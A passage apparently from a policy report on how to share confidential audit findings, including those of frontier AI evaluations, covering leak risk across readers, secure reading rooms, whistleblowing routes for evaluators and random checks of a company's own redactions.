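Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If every reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three readers and 18% with 20. A scheme should therefore show instructions for defeating a safeguard to only a few people, but can show a table of selection rates to many more. A secure reading room reduces the damage because readers have no copy to lose, though they can still remember what they read.

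Information can also leak to the audited body. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million for misconduct that included altering past audit work after it received stolen information from PCAOB insiders about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. An employer that learned which records a researcher planned to check could alter them first, so the secure room's operator should not show the employer the researcher's requests.

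The public version would be cheap to administer because the auditor has already calculated the ratios. Preparing applicant records, vetting researchers and staffing a secure room would cost much more. A small agency shouldn't have to build its own room. It could send the records to one run by a national statistics office, but only after a regulator had approved a project. *Outsider Oversight* warns that disclosure can also divert staff from more useful work, citing restaurant grading schemes that took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

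### Readers who see a fault but may not speak

A reader with confidential access may learn of a serious problem but be unable to tell the public what it is. In 2011 the US senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said publicly that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans. Because the interpretation was classified, they could not say what it was. The public could not have an informed debate about it until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

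A tiered scheme can reduce this risk by giving everyone who reads the confidential findings someone to report concerns to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators take a serious concern first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body. If these failed to act, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The paper proposes this last step as a near-future extension, because developers may be less willing to host voluntary reviews if evaluators can report them to the government. It also recommends that contracts protect whistleblowers.

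Readers should also be free to state their conclusions when they can't reveal the evidence. A researcher could say, "I have read the withheld pages, and they don't support the auditor's finding." The public couldn't check this statement, but a company that considered it unfair could release the pages.

### When the audited body makes the cuts

Self-redaction is the weakest point of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, and of the European and Illinois audit laws.

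An independent reviewer can discourage abuse by checking a random sample of the cuts a company makes to an audit report. Suppose a company makes 100 cuts and ten are unjustified. A reviewer who checked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one unjustified cut. After finding one, the reviewer could examine the rest at the company's expense. Because the company couldn't predict which cuts the reviewer would check, it would have a reason to justify them all.

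The reviewer would need the full report and the power to order publication. Illinois could give both to its attorney general and let the developer appeal to a court before anything is published. Where reviews are voluntary, the developer would have to agree to the reviewer in the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this now by naming an arbitrator whom the evaluator also trusts.
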